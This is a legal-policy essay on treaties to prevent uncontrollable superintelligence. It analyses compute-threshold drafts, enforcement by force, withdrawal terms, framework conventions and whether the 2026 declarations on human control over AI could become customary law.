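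The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a closer precedent. It forbids states to place nuclear weapons in orbit, which nobody had done. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had each declared that they did not intend to, and the General Assembly welcomed the declarations and called on every other state to do the same. States agreed to the ban for security reasons and did not need a prior rule against orbital weapons. As with the lasers, though, both powers could easily do without these weapons, because their missiles could already reach any target on Earth.

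### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The most detailed attempt to write a ban on development is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is an American non-profit that considers human extinction a likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. The first article of the draft agreement bars parties from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence, or trying to, "by any means". Each party must also prevent such development on its territory and refuse to permit "activities that materially advance toward" it.

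The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the working rules use the number of arithmetical operations that go into training a model:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | Free |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with the approval of American and Chinese inspectors |
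| More than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model beyond 10²³ operations | Banned |

The upper limit is slightly below what developers needed in 2025 for a model near the state of the art. People could go on using models that already existed. To enforce the limits, governments would bring every cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen of these chips, running at a realistic speed, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so the time they need is:

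10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years

Someone with an undeclared cluster just below the limit could therefore reach the monitored range quickly but would need two years to complete a banned run.

Better algorithms would gradually defeat this scheme. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run of 10²² operations would produce what took 10²⁴ at the start. They therefore also want to restrict research on more efficient training and better chips, though they concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea".

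The draft treats any unauthorised development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Inspectors would therefore not have to prove what a laboratory intended, which has been a problem under the Biological Weapons Convention. The rule is crude and would count a hospital's oversized diagnostic model as an attempt at superintelligence unless the hospital had obtained an exemption, but inspectors could measure whether a developer had exceeded the limits.

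### How the draft justifies a ban on development

Scher and colleagues reason in four steps:

1. A superintelligence that nobody can control could kill everyone, wherever its makers are.
2. Even a 10 per cent chance of this is unacceptable.
3. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it.
4. Governments must therefore stop development well short of the danger, because a ban on use would come too late.

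For the second step they cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The third step is the most persuasive, and it explains why the draft goes further than most weapons treaties. Baker reaches a similar view on legal grounds, noting that rules on particular uses would not address a system that malfunctions or escapes control in a permitted use.

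None of the four steps is a legal principle. The preamble refers to the death of all people and to earlier arms control agreements, but it does not mention humanitarian law, human rights or the duty to prevent harm to other states. In this respect the draft resembles the NPT, whose preamble was its model. A government that accepts the argument needs no further reason to sign. But the draft contains no legal argument that a lawyer could use to press a government that puts the risk at one in ten thousand and so has no reason to sign.

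*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) had already proposed a ban justified by the risk of catastrophe alone. It set a limit of 10²⁴ operations, and its preamble referred to the "catastrophic consequences" of an AI disaster. Like a disarmament treaty, it would have banned possessing and using systems above the limit as well as developing them. If adopted today, it would require companies to switch off many of the models people use every day.

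The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite show how to draft a clause, but they don't establish that states have a duty to accept it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedent shows that a plan can be put into effect, "not that it will be effective". They have good precedents for numerical limits. A 1974 treaty capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made navies scrap dozens of large warships to get below agreed limits.

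The treaty proposal cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's article on transfers and the blinding lasers protocol as precedents for its central ban, and acknowledges that both are weaker than what it proposes. The Biological Weapons Convention would have been a better choice, since it forbids development outright, but the proposal cites it for its review conferences instead. The precedents for restricting research are mostly American laws, such as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. These laws show that a government can restrict research at home, but they are little evidence of what rival governments would let each other inspect.

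The other published version of the text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about the same danger. Its drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law". The draft would create a council of fifteen states, the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten elected members. The version by Scher and colleagues starts with a council of two, the United States and China. Two governments could decide faster, but the other 190 or so would be accepting rules they had no vote in changing, which is the legitimacy problem Baker describes.

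### Enforcement by force

The draft's most serious legal problem is Article 12, which would let any party, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb a project trying to build superintelligence, even in a country that had never joined. Scher and colleagues base this on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also respond to an attack that is about to happen. But a company training a model is not carrying out an armed attack, and the danger might be years away.

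They also cite the American and Israeli air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. The strikes show that governments sometimes do such things, but they are poor evidence that the law allows it, since many states and lawyers called them illegal.

Parties to a treaty might be able to consent in advance to the use of force on their own territory, though lawyers dispute how far such consent goes. They cannot consent on behalf of a country that has not joined the treaty. Most lawyers regard the ban on aggression as a peremptory norm. Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty that conflicts with such a norm when states conclude it is entirely void, and a court may not strike out the conflicting clause and keep the rest.

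A sympathetic judge could avoid that result by reading the article as permitting only what the Charter already permits. Leaving the article out would be safer. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that an agreement could omit any mention of force, as similar ones often do, but they think an explicit threat deters better. They may be right about deterrence, but the gain doesn't seem worth putting the treaty's validity in doubt.

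### Getting out again

States usually know how they can leave a treaty before they sign it. Under the Vienna Convention, a member of a treaty with no exit clause can generally withdraw only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A fundamental change of circumstances can also end a state's obligations, but only under strict conditions. Most arms control treaties therefore let a member leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

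| Agreement | Duration | Notice | What has happened, or would happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years, then made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea announced its withdrawal; many states do not recognise it |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
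| Nuclear ban treaty | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody has left |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Unlimited | 12 months | A departing state gives up or disables its large chip clusters |
| Finke's proposal | 5 years, perhaps 2 more | 4 months | Members agree on conditions for relaxing the limits, or the treaty ends |

Finke assumes an agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit the computing power used to train AI, and asks when they should relax it. None of the treaties Finke surveys includes conditions for ending the whole agreement once it has achieved its purpose. The question is harder to avoid for AI because the members would give up large benefits for as long as the limit lasted.

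Each obvious test for when to relax the limit has a flaw. A long period without AI accidents would be fairly easy to verify, but anyone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an accident, and good behaviour by restricted systems is weak evidence about more powerful ones. Agreement among safety researchers would be a better guide to the danger, but governments might disagree with them about how much risk to take, and would see the researchers' verdict as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

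Finke therefore recommends imposing the limit first and setting the conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The plan is sensible given how little anyone knows now, but it rewards obstruction. A government that regretted signing could reject every proposal until the five years ran out, and companies could spend that time preparing for the treaty to end.

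Finke bases the four months' notice on how quickly a large data centre can be built. The fastest one completed took about four months. If a country outside the treaty acquired enough chips to match the leaders and started building, a member could give notice and leave in time to stay ahead.

Scher and colleagues want a year's notice for the opposite reason. Their notice period protects the remaining states, which would use it to make sure that the departing state could no longer build dangerous AI. After that, the departing state would still face the threat of force. These terms are severe because customary law does not already forbid building uncontrollable AI. If it did, the ban would still bind a state that left the treaty, because the Vienna Convention preserves any duty that a state has independently of the treaty it leaves. Without such a rule, the treaty has to provide for taking away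 the departing state's chips.

Harsh exit terms may also keep states from joining. A government that doubted the danger would be unlikely to agree to give up its data centres if it later withdrew. Finke would drop the right to withdraw altogether if no country outside the agreement could realistically build frontier AI. That would be better, but it requires nearly universal membership from the start.

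### A framework convention

Diplomats who cannot agree on a ban often begin with a framework convention, a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. The climate convention of 1992 works this way. Villalobos and Maas consider whether a framework convention would suit AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*.

They see two main advantages in a broad treaty. It might keep together countries with different priorities, such as the United States, which is concerned about the safety of models, and poorer countries, which want a share of the benefits. It could also let states write the technical rules later, when they know more about the technology. A detailed treaty negotiated in a hurry might lock in bad rules for decades, because large treaties are hard to amend.

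Starting with a framework treaty risks delay. The Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the climate convention, and the Paris Agreement twenty-two years after it. The ozone treaties are an exception, as the Montreal Protocol took effect only about four months after its framework convention. Villalobos and Maas observe that AI may cause harm that is more immediate or harder to repair than climate change, so a framework without specific rules could be a worse option than it appears.

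The proposed treaty is a hybrid. States would accept vague duties where they disagree and firm prohibitions where they already agree, with some means of checking compliance from the start. The prohibitions could cover highly advanced systems that plan over long periods or that might pursue goals their makers did not intend. The treaty would also list the protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines.

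Villalobos and Maas are probably too hopeful that states already agree on red lines. They cite General Assembly resolutions calling for AI that is "safe, secure, and trustworthy", but governments will agree to that wording long before they agree to stop a laboratory from training a model. The CCW is also a framework treaty. It produced the laser protocol in 1995, when the main powers wanted one, but it has produced only further talks on autonomous weapons. The framework structure does not make states want an agreement, though it makes one easier to write down once they do.

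Finke would impose restrictions first and settle the conditions for lifting them later, whereas an ordinary framework convention leaves the restrictions themselves for later. Finke's order is safer if the worst accidents cannot be undone. But governments would be much harder to persuade, because they would have to accept the restrictions before they had settled how much risk there was.

A framework convention could still be useful by creating the principle that current law lacks, which neither draft ban attempts to do. If 150 states accepted a general duty to keep advanced AI under human control, courts could derive substantial obligations from it despite its vagueness, as the ICJ did with the climate convention in its 2025 opinion. If states outside the treaty also came to act as though the duty bound them, it might eventually become customary international law.

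### Whether the November declarations are the start of custom

Some governments already talk as though such a principle existed. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind the core principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). A week earlier Guterres had asked for a global framework within a year. Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen that month. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke afterwards of "joint guardrails", while China, in its account of the talks, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

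For these statements to become customary law, states would have to act on them out of a sense of legal duty. The ICJ explained in 1969 that the practice must be "extensive and virtually uniform" and must include the states whose interests are specially affected. For frontier AI, those states are above all the United States and China.

Guterres's appeal counts for least because, like Türk's speech, it does not come from a state. Burnham spoke for a state, and official statements can be evidence of what a state believes the law to be. But he asked nations to come together behind a principle, which implies that they have not yet done so. He also accused nobody of breaking the law, as he would have if he thought it already required human control. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), he wants the G20 countries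 to reach a deal in 2027.

The Shenzhen talks are the most promising of the three because they involved the right two countries, the United States and China, but they are also the hardest to use. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. A lawyer would therefore have to derive a rule from two different summaries of a conversation. Even on Bessent's account, the agreement covered only military decisions, and a company can lose control of a model with no military use.

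State practice is weaker still, because governments continue to let companies train and release more powerful models without proof that anyone can control them. The Straits Times reports that Britain's AI Security Institute sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. A state that believed the law required human control would presumably insist on such proof before allowing the next model. When states' conduct differs this much from their declarations, a court would normally treat the declarations as aspirations.

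A state's declaration can bind it even without a treaty or custom. In 1974 the ICJ held that France had to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere because its president and ministers had publicly said it would. The Court looked for a clear undertaking and an intention to be bound. Burnham's principle is too general to qualify, but a prime minister's announcement that Britain would refuse to license any model its developer could not reliably shut down might.

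The history of weapons in orbit suggests how the November statements could lead to law. The American and Soviet declarations of 1963 were short and specific, and both governments kept to them until there was a treaty. Trump and Xi would first have to publish identically worded declarations, which could say that their countries will not permit the training of a system that its makers cannot stop. The General Assembly could then invite every other state to declare the same.
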